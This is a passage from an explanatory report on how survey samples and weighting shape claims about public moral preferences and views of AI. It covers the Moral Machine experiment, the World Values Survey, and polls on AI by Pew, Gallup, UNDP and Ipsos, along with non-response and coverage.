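The team also tried to correct the sample by post-stratification, for the United States only:

1. They took the American users who had filled in the survey. They dropped anyone who gave an age outside 15 to 75, or whose education was "vocational training" or "other".
2. They sorted these users into cells by age (6 levels), gender (2), income (5) and education (5), which makes 6 × 2 × 5 × 5 = 300 cells.
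3. They sorted 15 million records from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey into the same cells. The census records filled all 300 cells and the Moral Machine users filled 280. The 20 cells without users held less than 4% of the census records, and the team discarded them.
4. For each remaining cell, they divided its share of the census records by its share of the users. The result is the weight of every user in the cell.
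5. They estimated the nine effects again with these weights.

Suppose women over 65 with a low income and a high-school education make up 1% of the census records and 0.1% of the users. Each user in that group then gets a weight of 10. If young male graduates with a high income make up 1% of the records and 4% of the users, each user in that group gets a weight of 0.25.

Only the preference for sparing pedestrians changed much. The five strongest effects stayed in the same order and barely moved.

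This is less reassuring than it sounds, because reweighting can change an average only if the traits used for weighting predict the answers, and in the Moral Machine they hardly do. None of the six personal characteristics tested (age, gender, education, income, politics and religion) shifted any of the nine preferences by as much as 0.1. If men and women differ by 0.1, moving from 70% men to 50% changes the result by only 0.02 (0.2 × 0.1). The reweighting was therefore unlikely to change much, whether or not the sample was biased in other ways.

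Like all reweighting, this depends on the users in each cell resembling those who never visited the site, which Awad and colleagues call a strong assumption. A retired woman who takes an online quiz about car crashes may differ from her neighbors in ways that a census doesn't record, such as her interest in technology or her willingness to put a value on lives. The team would also have had to repeat the reweighting for the other 129 countries in its comparison, and the data for that are hard to get.

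### Visitors, countries and populations

The global results are weighted by the number of decisions each country's visitors made. This is close to respondent weighting, but it counts decisions instead of people. The largest national sample, 448,125 people, is about a fifth of all users.

In the supplement, Awad and colleagues discuss two alternatives to weighting each country by its share of visitors. Equal weights would count Luxembourg as much as the most populous countries, and population weights would give much of the weight to China and India. They call each of the three options "both justifiable and open to criticism". For the global result they kept the visitor shares, again treating users as a sample of the people who matter most for this technology. Either alternative would have required them to assume, for instance, that Indians who took the test resemble Indians who did not.

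"The Moral Machine experiment" implicitly uses a different weighting rule when it compares countries, counting each one equally whether it has 101 respondents or over 4,000 times as many. It computes the nine effects for each of the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents, then standardizes each effect so that a country's score shows how far it lies above or below the average country. A clustering program then merges the most similar countries step by step, treating each country as a single point.

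The program found three large clusters:

- **Western:** North America and much of Europe. These countries had a stronger preference for letting the car stay on course.
- **Eastern:** East Asian countries such as Japan and Taiwan, and mainly Muslim countries such as Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker here.
- **Southern:** Latin America, France and some territories with French influence. These countries had a stronger preference for sparing women and the fit, and a weaker one for sparing people over pets.

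Some of these positions are uncertain because the smallest samples provide little data. If a country has 101 respondents and each completes one session, its estimate for age is based on 202 dilemmas. Even if these are independent, an effect of 0.49 has a margin of error of about ±0.12. Most countries' estimates for age lie between roughly 0.4 and 0.6, so chance alone could move a country with a small sample across much of that range.

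*Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (Ng and Kasneci, 2026) uses scores for 117 of the countries. Every country prefers on balance to spare more people over fewer, the young over the old, and people of higher status over those of lower status, so the choice of country weights can change the strength of these average preferences but not their direction. Weighting by population would move the average toward the Eastern cluster, which includes China and India, and would presumably weaken the preference for the young without removing it. These conclusions apply to the general population only if each country's visitors to the site lean the same way as its other residents, even if not equally strongly.

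Standardizing also protects the clusters from sampling errors that are the same in every country. If the sample overestimates every country's preference for sparing the young by 0.1, subtracting the international average removes the error completely. Errors that differ between countries remain, and one may explain why users in countries with more economic inequality had a stronger preference for sparing people of higher status. Inequality may affect people's morals, or, as Awad and colleagues suggest, high-status people may have been especially overrepresented among visitors from unequal countries and spared people like themselves.

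The team considers it a good sign for the data that the clusters make geographic sense. When they cut the tree into nine clusters and paired these with the nine groups of a well-known cultural map, 54% of the countries fell into matching pairs, far more than in 1,000 random groupings. Users' choices also differed more from American ones in countries that the World Values Survey places culturally further from the United States. These comparisons are decent evidence that the site picked up real differences between countries, but they can't detect a bias shared by visitors everywhere, which would distort the global averages.

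### What 2.3 million volunteers are worth

The statistician Xiao-Li Meng showed how much damage self-selection can do to a large sample in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data* (2018). Let N be the size of the population, n the number of people who answer, and f = n ÷ N the share who do. Let R be 1 for people who answer and 0 for everyone else, and let G be a person's opinion. The average among those who answer is the population average of R × G divided by f. Subtracting the true average of G leaves the covariance of R and G divided by f, which can be rewritten as

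error = ρ × √((1 − f) ÷ f) × σ

where ρ is the correlation between answering and opinion, and σ is the standard deviation of opinion in the population. This is an identity and holds for any sample. A random sample keeps ρ close to zero, and nothing does so on an open website.

Comparing this error with that of a simple random sample, as Kish's formula does for unequal weights, gives

effective sample size = f ÷ ((1 − f) × ρ²)

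If 2.3 million of the world's roughly 5.5 billion adults volunteer, or about one in 2,400, and the correlation is 0.005, the effective sample size is 0.000418 ÷ 0.000025, or about 17. An estimate from these volunteers would be about as accurate as one from 17 adults picked at random. If the world's adults split evenly on a question, the website's results would show about 62% for one side, with a conventional margin of error of less than a tenth of a percentage point.

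The correlation of 0.005 is an assumption. Nobody has measured it for the Moral Machine, and doing so would require knowing what all adults think. Meng used 0.005 for American election surveys, partly because he had found a correlation of about that size among Trump voters in 2016. In his example, 2.3 million people made up 1% of American voters and were worth about as much as a random sample of 400. At the same correlation, a sample of that size is worth less in a larger population.

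It is debatable whether the figure applies here. When so few people take part, even a correlation of 0.005 implies quite strong self-selection, as the table shows for a question on which the world's adults are evenly split.

| Assumed correlation | Supporters' chance of taking part, relative to opponents' | Error | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 1.05 times | 1.2 points | 1,673 |
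| 0.001 | 1.10 times | 2.4 points | 418 |
| 0.005 | 1.65 times | 12.2 points | 17 |
| 0.01 | 2.91 times | 24.4 points | 4 |

In Meng's American example, supporters of one side were only about 10% more likely to answer than supporters of the other. If self-selection on the Moral Machine were equally mild, the correlation would be 0.001 and the volunteers would be as informative as about 400 randomly chosen people, instead of 17. Both numbers are far below 2.3 million, but the difference between them matters because 400 random people are enough to detect a large majority.

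The formula also gives the amount of self-selection that would produce each result in an evenly divided world. The 53 to 47 preference for letting the car stay on course could appear if people with that preference were 13% more likely to visit the site, which is easy to imagine. To produce the preference for the young, people who would spare the young would have to be almost three times as likely to visit as people who would spare the old. That is harder to believe, but the 74.5% figure could still be inaccurate. These calculations make the simplifying assumption that each user always answers the same way.

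Large volunteer samples have sometimes produced badly wrong results, as later figures showed. In 1936 the *Literary Digest*, an American magazine, received more than two million postal ballots and predicted that Alf Landon would beat Franklin Roosevelt, who won 46 of the 48 states. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimated US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared survey estimates with official vaccination records. A survey of Facebook users with about 250,000 responses a week overestimated uptake by 17 percentage points in May 2021, while a more carefully recruited panel of about 1,000 people gave reliable estimates.

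Self-selection can distort percentages more than it distorts rankings. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, used another part of the same website to put three versions of the trolley problem to 70,000 people. By their estimate, a third were young, college-educated men. With each country weighted equally, 81% would divert a runaway trolley so that it killed one person instead of five, 72% would do so if the one person's body was what stopped the trolley, and 51% would push a man off a footbridge to stop it. The order was the same in all 42 countries. Everyone in the sample answered all three questions, so volunteers unusually willing to sacrifice people would raise all three percentages without necessarily changing their order. The team acknowledges that the 51% may be high because of who took part.

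### Turning visitors into voters

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) used Moral Machine answers to build a system that makes decisions. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* treats 1,303,778 users as voters and fits a model to 18,254,285 of their choices. Each user has 23 weights, one for each feature of a crash, such as the number of children or whether the victims are passengers. The method averages everyone's weights, and Feffer and colleagues later criticized this averaging for its effect on minorities.

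Every user counts once in the average, so people who played many sessions have no extra influence. This doesn't correct anything else about the sample. If 70% of the users are men, men get 70% of the weight, and each country's weight depends on how many of its people used the website.

Noothigattu and colleagues measured the system's accuracy by how often the averaged model picked the same winner as an election among the separate models of individual users. Accuracy was 98.2% with two options to choose from and 95.1% with ten. Both sides of the comparison use the same volunteers, so accuracy could be just as high with an unrepresentative sample, such as one made up entirely of 25-year-old engineers.

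The individual models are also rough. In a test with artificial voters and only 10 features, 30 choices per voter were enough to find the right winner 84.3% of the time. Real users made about 14 choices each, for 23 features. The researchers expect averaging over many people to cancel out much of the noise. That is reasonable for random mistakes, but averaging does not remove a bias that most volunteers share, however many take part.

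The paper's discussion of limitations covers hasty answers, the small number of choices per user and the selection of features, but not who the voters were. It describes a related project that chose its voters better, for a Pittsburgh nonprofit that distributes donated food. Researchers on that project identified the people with a stake in the decision and asked a few dozen of them, including donors, recipient organizations, volunteers and employees. Those voters may have represented their target population better than 1.3 million visitors represent society.

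### Allowing equal treatment

A survey that restricts people's answers can mislead even if its sample is perfect. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, suspected that the Moral Machine had found preferences for some lives over others because its users had no option to treat lives equally. They recruited about 3,000 people in the United States and Britain through Prolific, a company that pays people to answer surveys. They matched both samples to the national population on age, gender and ethnicity, though older people remained somewhat underrepresented. Removing the 647 people who failed attention checks left 1,174 Americans and 1,178 Britons.

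They divided these people at random into two groups. One group had to choose, for example, between a car that kills men to save women and a car that kills women to save men. The other group could also choose a car that treats men and women equally. In the first group, 87.7% chose to save women, but in the second, 97.9% chose equal treatment. Equal treatment was the most popular answer on every factor except the number of lives. For age, about 80% chose it.

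This bears on the rules for self-driving cars that a German government ethics commission proposed in 2017, which forbid distinctions by age. Awad and colleagues wrote that the age rule clashed with a strong public preference for sparing the young and predicted a "strong backlash" on the day a car sacrificed children. Given Bigman and Gray's results, most people might favor the German rule if they had the option.

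In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues from the Moral Machine team objected that the first two options contained the word "kill" and the third did not. One could describe the third option as a car that will "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". In a second study, Bigman and Gray had used a more neutral third option, a car that decides whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. By the team's count, support for equality fell by 16 to 27 points on half of the questions. It was still 92.6% for gender, 88.8% for fitness and 84.7% for status, so the wording explains some but not most of the result. The exception was the question about obeying the law, where 53.1% now preferred to spare people who crossed legally.

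The team also had unpublished data from sliders that users could move after a session, one for each factor, with the midpoint meaning equal treatment. The midpoint was the most common answer for gender, fitness, pedestrians and staying on course, but not for species, number, age or obeying the law. Users' slider answers clearly contradicted their earlier choices only on social status, where they had tended to save people of higher status but then asked for equality.

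Together, the two teams' data allow a rough separation of sampling effects from question effects.

| | Forced choice | Equal treatment possible |
|---|---|---|
| Moral Machine users | Weak preference for women, strong preference for the young | Equality most common for gender, but not for age |
| US and UK panel members | 87.7% save women | 97.9% choose equality for gender, about 80% for age |

The question affects answers about gender far more than the sample does. Both groups favored women when they had to choose between men and women, but favored equality when that was an option. Bigman and Gray's experiment provides the clearest evidence because it randomly assigned participants to the two questions, so the difference between 87.7% for women and 97.9% for equality can't be due to who took part.

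The results for age are harder to interpret. Moral Machine users still favored the young on the sliders, while the panels favored equality. The two samples may hold different views, but they were also asked different questions. Each slider started at a position that the computer had estimated from the user's earlier choices, so a user who wanted equality often had to move it to the middle. On at least one factor, only about a third of users moved the slider at all. Asking both samples identical questions would test whether their views differ.

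The samples also agree less in the forced choice than Bigman and Gray suggest. They write that their results closely match those of the Moral Machine, and the preferences do point the same way. But an overwhelming majority of the panel, 87.7%, chose to spare women, which was one of the weakest preferences on the website. This is probably because gender was the only difference between the victims in the panel's question, whereas the website varied other features of the crash at the same time. Both panels also consisted of people who answer online surveys in two rich, English-speaking countries, so their agreement with the website's users is weak evidence about people who are not online.

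### A human benchmark for language models

Researchers still use the responses of visitors from 2016 and 2017 as a standard for AI systems. In *Exploring Persona-Dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment*, Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2025) gave three language models 10,000 crash dilemmas. They treated the nine effects as coordinates and measured the distance between each model and the human results. GPT-4o came closest, at 0.85, followed by GPT-3.5 at 1.02 and Llama 2 at 1.23. They also told the models to answer as people from Western or Eastern countries. For the human comparison, they averaged the countries in each region and weighted each one by its number of responses, so the Eastern average mostly reflects the Eastern countries that sent the most visitors.

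Ng and Kasneci turned the crashes into questions about whom a robot should help first, and collected 57,600 decisions from four models. They used national scores for the United States, China, Japan and Mexico, on a scale from 0 for the country with the weakest preference to 1 for the strongest. For sparing more lives, Japan scores 0 and the United States 0.68. The models tracked these differences nearly twice as well in Western languages as in Chinese and Japanese. The scores compare countries, so a bias shared by all visitors has little effect on them. But if the site's Chinese visitors were less typical of China than its American visitors were of the United States, some of the models' apparent failure in Chinese would come from error in the benchmark. Ng and Kasneci treat the scores as a description that later data can revise, not as a standard of right conduct.

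Benchmarks of this kind also inherit the Moral Machine's forced choice. A model that spares men and women equally often has a gender effect of zero. By Kim and colleagues' measure, that takes it further from human opinion, although nearly everyone in Bigman and Gray's study wanted equal treatment when they had the option.

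## National probability surveys

Picking respondents at random, instead of waiting for volunteers, avoids most of the self-selection that weakens the Moral Machine's results. But it requires a frame that covers nearly everyone in the country and staff who can find the people selected, so each response costs much more. National samples therefore tend to have one or two thousand people, which is enough for a margin of error of two or three points if the people who refuse don't differ much from those who answer.

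The World Values Survey is the largest non-commercial project of this kind. Academic teams have run it in waves since 1981 in more than 120 countries and territories. The seventh wave, from 2017 to 2022, covered 64.

### From household to respondent

In each country, the target population is everyone aged 18 or over who has lived in a private household there for the past six months. Countries where people can vote at 16 or 17 may use that as the minimum age instead. The target population includes foreign residents, whom a list of voters would leave out. It excludes prisoners, soldiers in barracks, nursing-home residents and people without a home.

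Sampling procedures differ by country, and many teams sample in several stages. A team might pick districts at random, then smaller areas within them, then households, then one adult in each. Some teams have no good list of addresses and use a random route instead, with the interviewer starting at a random point and following a fixed rule, such as knocking on every fifth door. A scientific committee reviewed each country's design before fieldwork began.

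Interviewers conducted most of the survey face to face, reading from a printed or electronic questionnaire. Australia, Canada and the Netherlands used web or postal questionnaires, and the United States used the web and telephone. Each team had to translate the questions into every language spoken by at least 15% of the population.

The survey's targets are effective sample sizes of 1,200 for countries with more than 2 million people, 1,000 for smaller ones, and at least 1,500 for very large and diverse ones such as China and Brazil. Reaching them usually takes more interviews than that, because neighbors tend to give similar answers. If interviewers question 10 people in each neighborhood and the correlation between neighbors' answers is 0.05, an effective sample of 1,200 requires 1,200 × (1 + 9 × 0.05) = 1,740 interviews. Egypt's team conducted 1,200 interviews, which meets the target only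 if neighbors' answers there are no more alike than strangers' answers.

The biggest gap in version 5.0 of the World Values Survey data, published in 2022, is India, which has about 18% of the world's people. South Africa, Saudi Arabia and Israel are also missing, and only Ethiopia, Kenya, Nigeria and Zimbabwe represent sub-Saharan Africa. France, Italy and Spain are absent too, but a sister project, the European Values Study, covers them. In the master questionnaire, interviewers introduce the study as one of "samples representing most of the world's people", which is accurate because the 64 places included hold roughly three-fifths of humanity. The coverage formula still applies to missing countries, as it does to missing households. If Indians differ from everyone else by 10 points on a question, leaving them out shifts a population-weighted world average by 0.18 × 10 = 1.8 points.

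### One dataset, three weights

The within-country weight starts from each person's chance of selection. If an interviewer questions one randomly chosen adult per household, an adult who lives alone is certain to be chosen once the household is selected, while someone who lives with three other adults has a one in four chance. The second person's answer therefore needs four times the weight of the first person's. National teams had to document these chances so that the weights could be calculated. Post-stratification can then adjust the weights. Neither step should change the country's weight relative to other countries.

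The "equilibrated" weight is country weighting, since it makes every country's sample count as 1,000 people. In the Chinese data file of the World Values Survey (2023), the weight is 0.32938 for each of the 3,036 respondents, which adds up to 1,000. Egypt's 1,200 respondents need a weight of 0.833 each to reach the same total. Andorra has fewer than 80,000 inhabitants but the same total weight as China, so each Andorran has about 18,000 times the influence of each Chinese person.

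The population weight is the number of people each respondent represents. In the Egyptian file of the World Values Survey (2023), it is 82,016.66 for every respondent. The table also gives the weights for China and Chile (World Values Survey, 2023) and Turkey (World Values Survey, 2024).

| Country | Respondents | Equilibrated weight | Population weight | People represented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
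| China | 3,036 | 0.329 | 458,827 | 1,393 million |
| Egypt | 1,200 | 0.833 | 82,017 | 98.4 million |
| Turkey | 2,415 | 0.414 | 34,095 | 82.3 million |
| Chile | 1,000 | 1.000 | 18,730 | 18.7 million |

The last column, which multiplies respondents by population weight, shows that the weight uses total population. Egypt had about 98 million inhabitants of all ages in 2018 and China about 1.39 billion, while their adult populations were much smaller. The survey interviews almost only adults, but its weights also count children.

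Weighting countries by total population rather than adult population favors adults in young countries. Roughly 40% of Egyptians and 20% of Chinese people were under 18, so each Egyptian adult represents 1 ÷ 0.6 = 1.67 people and each Chinese adult 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25. An Egyptian adult therefore counts for a third more than a Chinese adult. One could defend this because children also have interests at stake, but it uses adults' answers to represent children who were not surveyed.

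The European Values Study (2022) avoids the problem by dividing the target population (adults) by the sample size, and then by 10,000 to keep the numbers small. By that method, each Egyptian respondent would stand for about 49,000 people instead of 82,000. Its documentation is also firmer about using the weights, requiring analysts to apply population weights whenever they analyze different countries together, so that small countries don't count for too much.

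The choice of weight matters a good deal even among these four countries. China has 40% of the 7,651 respondents, but 25% of the total weight under the equilibrated weight and 87% under the population weight. By Kish's formula, the four samples have an effective size of about 6,200 with equilibrated weights and 3,900 with population weights, before accounting for losses from within-country weights or clustering. The population-weighted figure would be far lower if the Chinese team had conducted only 1,200 interviews.

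### Values without machines

The questionnaire has sections on social values, trust, the economy, security, religion, ethics, politics, and science and technology, but none on AI. Interviewers ask whether "more emphasis on the development of technology" would be a good thing, a bad thing or neither. They also ask whom respondents would not want as neighbors and which qualities children should learn at home, including independence, obedience and tolerance.

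Some questions are relevant to who should write an AI's rules. Respondents rate their confidence in major companies, universities, their government and the United Nations. They also place themselves on a ten-point scale between wanting international organizations to be effective and wanting them to be democratic, which is similar to the choice between having experts write the rules and consulting the public.

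Using such answers to decide how a chatbot should behave requires an inference that the respondents never made. Parents who value obedience might want a chatbot to refuse to help a teenager hide something from them, but they might also object to its interfering in family matters at all. Researchers nonetheless use the survey to score language models, partly because few other datasets cover so many countries with such careful samples. According to the Center for Political Studies' *World Values Survey (WVS)*, the eighth wave began in January 2024 and should run until the end of 2026.

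### Three polls about AI itself

The United Nations Development Programme, Gallup and the Pew Research Center have asked people in many countries directly about AI. Their questions cover hopes, fears, use and trust, which are closer to the subject of AI behavior than the topics in the World Values Survey, but they don't cover what an AI system should do in a particular situation.

UNDP's *2025 Global Survey on AI and Human Development* (2025) covered 21 countries in 36 languages, "representing 63% of the world's population". The polling company GeoPoll interviewed 21,214 people between November 2024 and January 2025, with 1,000 to 1,034 in each country. It used telephone interviews in 19 countries and web panels in Germany and the United States. The 63% is roughly the 21 countries' share of the world's population. It counts children, as well as people interviewers could not have called, such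 as villagers in Bangladesh without phones.

It is unclear how far this survey used probability sampling. UNDP says random digit dialing, in which a computer generates phone numbers, was used "in some cases", together with quotas for age, gender and education. Random dialing gives everyone with a phone some chance of being called, but with quotas, a person's chance of inclusion also depends on how quickly others like them answer. The German and American panels were probability-based.

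The methodology note gives no weights and no formula for combining countries. If the team pooled all the answers, the result would be almost the same as weighting countries equally, because the samples are nearly equal in size. The Comoros, with fewer than a million people, would count about as much as India. Weighting by population would give India and China 56% of the total and cut the effective sample size from 21,214 to about 5,800. In UNDP's 2025 Human Development Report, which drew on the survey, about half of respondents thought AI could automate their jobs and about six in ten expected it to improve their employment. Without the formula, readers can't tell whether these figures describe the combined population or an average across countries.

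Pew's design is much better documented. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) covers 25 countries, with 28,333 respondents outside the United States and 5,023 Americans for the main questions. Interviewers worked by phone in 13 countries, most of them rich, and face to face in 10, most of them poorer. In Australia and the United States, respondents came from panels that recruit members at random. Face-to-face interviews are expensive, but they reach people in India or Nigeria whom a phone poll would miss.

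Pew recruits its American panel by mailing invitations to addresses drawn from a postal file that covers 90% to 98% of the population, and asks the adult in each household with the next birthday to take part. It then weights the members who answer to match the country on age, education, race, region, party, religion, internet use and volunteering. Pew includes volunteering because people who volunteer are probably also more willing to answer surveys. After refusals and dropouts at every stage, only about 3% of those invited answer a given survey, so the results depend heavily on these weights. The margin of error for the 5,023 Americans is 1.6 points, which corresponds to an effective sample of about 3,750.

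Gallup's project is the largest. For its World Poll, Gallup usually interviews about 1,000 people aged 15 or over in each country, by phone where most people have one and face to face elsewhere. It weights each sample to national statistics. *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*, by Lau and Nugroho, describes the new questions. Gallup tested them in four countries and is asking them in more than 140 during 2026, in partnership with Microsoft. Interviewers first ask whether people have heard of AI, and skip the questions on use and attitudes for those who haven't.

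The first results, from 37 countries, came out in September 2026. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports that a median of 81% of people knew of AI tools. Positive feelings outweighed negative ones everywhere except the United States, Egypt and Palestine. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that in 25 countries, most people aware of AI expected it to improve their daily lives, and in 18, most of them expected it to benefit their country.

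| Survey | Size | Mode | "Global" figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Values Survey, wave 7 | 64 countries and territories | Mostly face to face | Depends on the weight the analyst picks |
| UNDP | 21 countries, 21,214 people | Phone, with two web panels | No published formula |
| Poushter and colleagues (Pew) | 25 countries, about 33,000 people | Phone, face to face, two panels | Median of countries |
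| Gallup World Poll 2026 | First 37 of over 140 countries | Phone or face to face | Median, or a count of countries |

### The country in the middle

In Pew's 25 countries, the median share of adults who feel mainly concerned about AI's spread into daily life is 34%. The median is 16% for those who feel mainly excited and 42% for those who feel both equally. Each median is the middle value when the 25 national percentages are sorted. The global figure of 34% for concern is therefore the percentage for the Netherlands, which ranks thirteenth.

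A median counts each country once, as country weighting does, but it ignores how far the other countries are from the middle. If 140 million more Indian adults became mainly concerned, raising India's figure from 19% to 33%, the median would stay at 34%, but if 300,000 more Dutch adults did, raising the Netherlands' figure from 34% to 36%, the median would rise to 35%.

This insensitivity is useful when a national sample goes badly wrong. The error shifts an average of countries, but usually doesn't change the median unless it moves that country across the middle of the ranking. Pollsters can also explain medians easily, without claiming to describe a world population they never sampled. But medians depend on which countries are polled. Pew's 25 exclude China and include nine members of the European Union, which gives the EU 36% of the places in the ranking although it has about 10% of the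 people in those countries.

Gallup's medians will shift as results arrive from the other hundred or so countries, because the first 37 are not a random selection. Pablo Diego-Rosell, the Gallup scientist in charge of the analysis, told Gault that he had not yet seen results from France or Germany. This problem affects counts such as "34 of 37 countries" even more, because they record only whether each country is above or below a threshold.

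### Pew's results under other weights

Poushter and colleagues publish the percentages for every country, so anyone can recompute the global figures. The table shows those figures recomputed with the UN's estimates of total population for 2025.

| Method | More concerned | More excited | Have heard a lot about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median of countries (Pew) | 34% | 16% | 34% |
| Country weighting | 34.7% | 15.8% | 33.4% |
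| Population weighting | 29.4% | 15.1% | 24.3% |

Concern leads excitement under every method, so Pew's main conclusion doesn't depend on this choice, though the lead shrinks from 18 or 19 points to 14. Awareness changes much more. About a third of adults have heard a lot about AI in the typical country on Pew's list, but the share falls to about a quarter when countries are weighted by population. Awareness closely follows national income, with a correlation of 0.81, and most people in these 25 countries live in the poorer ones.

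India accounts for most of the difference, because it has 41% of the total population and only 14% of Indians have heard a lot about AI. India also lowers the figure for concern, partly because about a quarter of Indian respondents gave no answer (the three answers on concern and excitement add up to 74%), compared with 2% in the United States. Counting only the people who answered, concern is 37% under country weighting and 34% under population weighting, which halves the gap between the two methods.

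If the other samples are similar in size to one another, Pew's large American sample would make up 15% of the total under respondent weighting, and concern would be about 36%.

These figures also allow a rough test of the World Values Survey's practice of weighting adults by total population. Replacing total population with estimates of the adult population raises concern from 29.4% to about 30%. Nigeria's share falls from 6.6% to about 4.5%, because half of Nigerians are children, but no other country's share changes by as large a proportion. The difference is negligible for this question but would be larger in a survey with more African countries, or on a question on which young and old countries differ.

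The choice of method has a much larger effect on trust. Pew asked whether people trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, and the median across countries was 55%. Trust was highest in India (89%), followed by Indonesia (74%) and Israel (72%), and lowest in Greece (22%). The United States stood at 44%. The population-weighted result would be 56% if all the remaining countries matched Greece and 76% if they all matched Israel, so it must lie between those figures and is probably near 70%. The same answers could therefore be summarized as "just over half" or "about seven in ten", and a government that wants to justify national control over AI would have reason to quote the higher figure.

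Fewer people trusted other regulators, with a median of 53% trusting the EU, 37% the United States and 27% China. This is the closest Pew comes to asking who should decide how AI behaves, and the answers reflect people's general opinion of each government more than anything specific to AI.

### Opposite headlines

Pew and Gallup each published a survey of 37 countries in September 2026, five days apart, and the results seemed to contradict each other. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) reports pessimism about jobs and economic inequality, and growing concern in some places. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reports that optimism outweighs concern.

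In Pew's 2025 figures, excitement was more common than concern in only two of 25 countries, Israel and South Korea, while in Gallup's poll positive feelings led in 34 of 37. Both organizations sample carefully and count each country once, so weighting can't explain much of the difference. The polls covered different sets of countries, which may explain some of it. A change in mood between the two years is less plausible, because in countries where Pew found a change in concern, concern had grown.

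The differences between the questions would produce this result by themselves. Pew asked people to weigh concern against excitement and let them say that the two were equal, which was the most common answer in many countries. Gallup asked a separate yes-or-no question about each feeling. Someone who finds chatbots enjoyable and slightly worrying can report a positive feeling to Gallup and still tell Pew that concern comes first. A person can also expect AI to help their own career, as most of UNDP's respondents did, and still expect it to reduce the number of jobs in the country.

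The two polls agree more closely on which countries' publics are most worried. Americans topped Pew's list in 2025, with 50% mainly concerned and 10% mainly excited, and they are among the three exceptions in Gallup's. In Pew's 2026 survey, 71% of Americans expected AI to lead to fewer jobs, the third-highest share of any country, according to TechSpot's *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market* (2026). Gallup also found high worry in Canada, Britain and the Netherlands. As with the Moral Machine, comparisons between countries are more reliable than the percentages.

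Gallup's opening question about awareness also affects its results because it screens out people who haven't heard of AI. If 81% of adults have heard of AI and a bare majority of them expect benefits, that majority is only 41% of all adults. Awareness is lower in many poor countries. In Pew's survey, fewer than half of the people in India and Kenya had heard even a little about AI. Screening out people who haven't heard of AI is sensible if the aim is to measure informed opinion. But AI can still affect them, for example when a bank uses it to turn down their loan applications, and the results omit their views on how it should behave.

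## Non-response, literacy and language

Gallup deliberately skips its attitude questions for people who haven't heard of AI. Surveys miss many other people unintentionally. A polling firm may sample someone's address but never learn their opinion because they are offline, can't read the questionnaire, speak another language or don't want to share their views with a stranger.

### What each kind of interview requires

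About 2 billion people, or 24% of the world's population, do not use the internet, according to the United Nations agency for digital technologies (ITU, 2026). Internet use ranges from 93% in high-income countries to 32% in low-income ones, and is lower in rural areas (63%) than in cities (82%). Mobile phone ownership is more common than internet use, at 84% of people aged 10 or over, though it is only 57% in low-income countries.

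Many people also can't read a questionnaire. *Advancing inclusive education in a digital world*, from the UN Department of Economic and Social Affairs, reports that 739 million people lacked basic literacy in 2024, two-thirds of them women. Adult literacy was 88%, but the standard is low. According to Our World in Data's *Literacy rates among adults* (2026), it requires people to read and write a simple sentence about their daily life, and doesn't show whether they could fill out a job application. OpenAI's participants had to compare four long chatbot replies, which is harder than either of those tasks.

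| Mode | What the respondent needs | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Web | Internet access, fluent reading, some practice with online forms | Misses about two-thirds of people in low-income countries |
| Phone interview | A phone, a signal, a language in common with the interviewer | Many people ignore unknown numbers |
| Recorded voice | A phone, a recording in a familiar language, the ability to answer by pressing keys | Nobody can explain a word, and hanging up is easy |
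| Face to face | Being at home, opening the door, a language in common with the interviewer | Expensive, and the least private |

Suppose people without access are 20 points less likely to favor a rule than people with it. In a typical low-income country, the coverage formula gives an error of 0.68 × 20 = 13.6 points for a web survey and 0.43 × 20 = 8.6 points for a phone survey.

Online samples can greatly overstate how familiar people in a poorer country are with AI. Ipsos' *Our Life With AI 2025 Topline* (2026) reports results from online samples in 21 countries, and Poushter and colleagues asked a similar question face to face in the poorer ones.

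| Country | Ipsos: know nothing about AI tools | Pew: have heard nothing about AI |
|---|---|---|
| India | 6% | 35% |
| Nigeria | 5% | 32% |
| South Africa | 10% | 34% |
| Brazil | 11% | 30% |
| Japan | 21% | 11% |
| Germany | 18% | 4% |
| United States | 18% | 5% |

Fewer people should know something about AI tools than have heard of AI, so Ipsos should find more people without that knowledge than Pew finds who haven't heard of AI. It does in the three rich countries, but in the other four it finds far fewer. The most likely reason is that Ipsos's online samples leave out people who are offline, although respondents in some countries may also overrate their knowledge more. In the Ipsos survey, 39% of Indians say they know a lot about AI tools, compared with 8% of Americans. In Pew's, 14% of Indians and 47% of Americans say they have heard a lot about AI.

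### Invitations that go unanswered

People who are easy to reach may still refuse. Pew's June 2025 survey of Americans had a response rate of 88%, but that counts only the panel members Pew invited. Earlier, 11% of the households Pew approached answered a recruitment survey, 73% of the people it then invited to join the panel agreed, and 34% of those who joined were still active in June. The cumulative response rate across all these steps was about 3%.

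Response rates differ widely between countries and survey modes. The response rate for Pew's American phone polls fell from 36% in 1997 to 6% in 2018. In Britain, the rate for the Labour Force Survey, which supplies official unemployment figures, had fallen to about 17% by late 2023. The Demographic and Health Surveys, which are government-backed and conducted through home interviews in poorer countries, often get answers from more than 90% of the people selected. UNDP used web panels in Germany and the United States partly because fewer people there answer phone surveys. Its methodology note gives no response rates for any of the survey's 21 countries.

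Approval among non-responders, like approval among people missing from a frame, could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. If a share r of people answer and a share p of those who answer approve of a rule, approval among everyone lies between r × p and r × p + (1 − r). When 60% answer and 70% of them approve, overall approval is between 42% and 82%. The economist Charles Manski is known for arguing that researchers should publish such limits before adding assumptions that narrow them.

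In that example, the majority is fairly safe, because it would disappear only if fewer than 20% of the non-responders approved (8 of the missing 40 percentage points). At lower response rates, 70% approval among responders is much weaker evidence of a majority.

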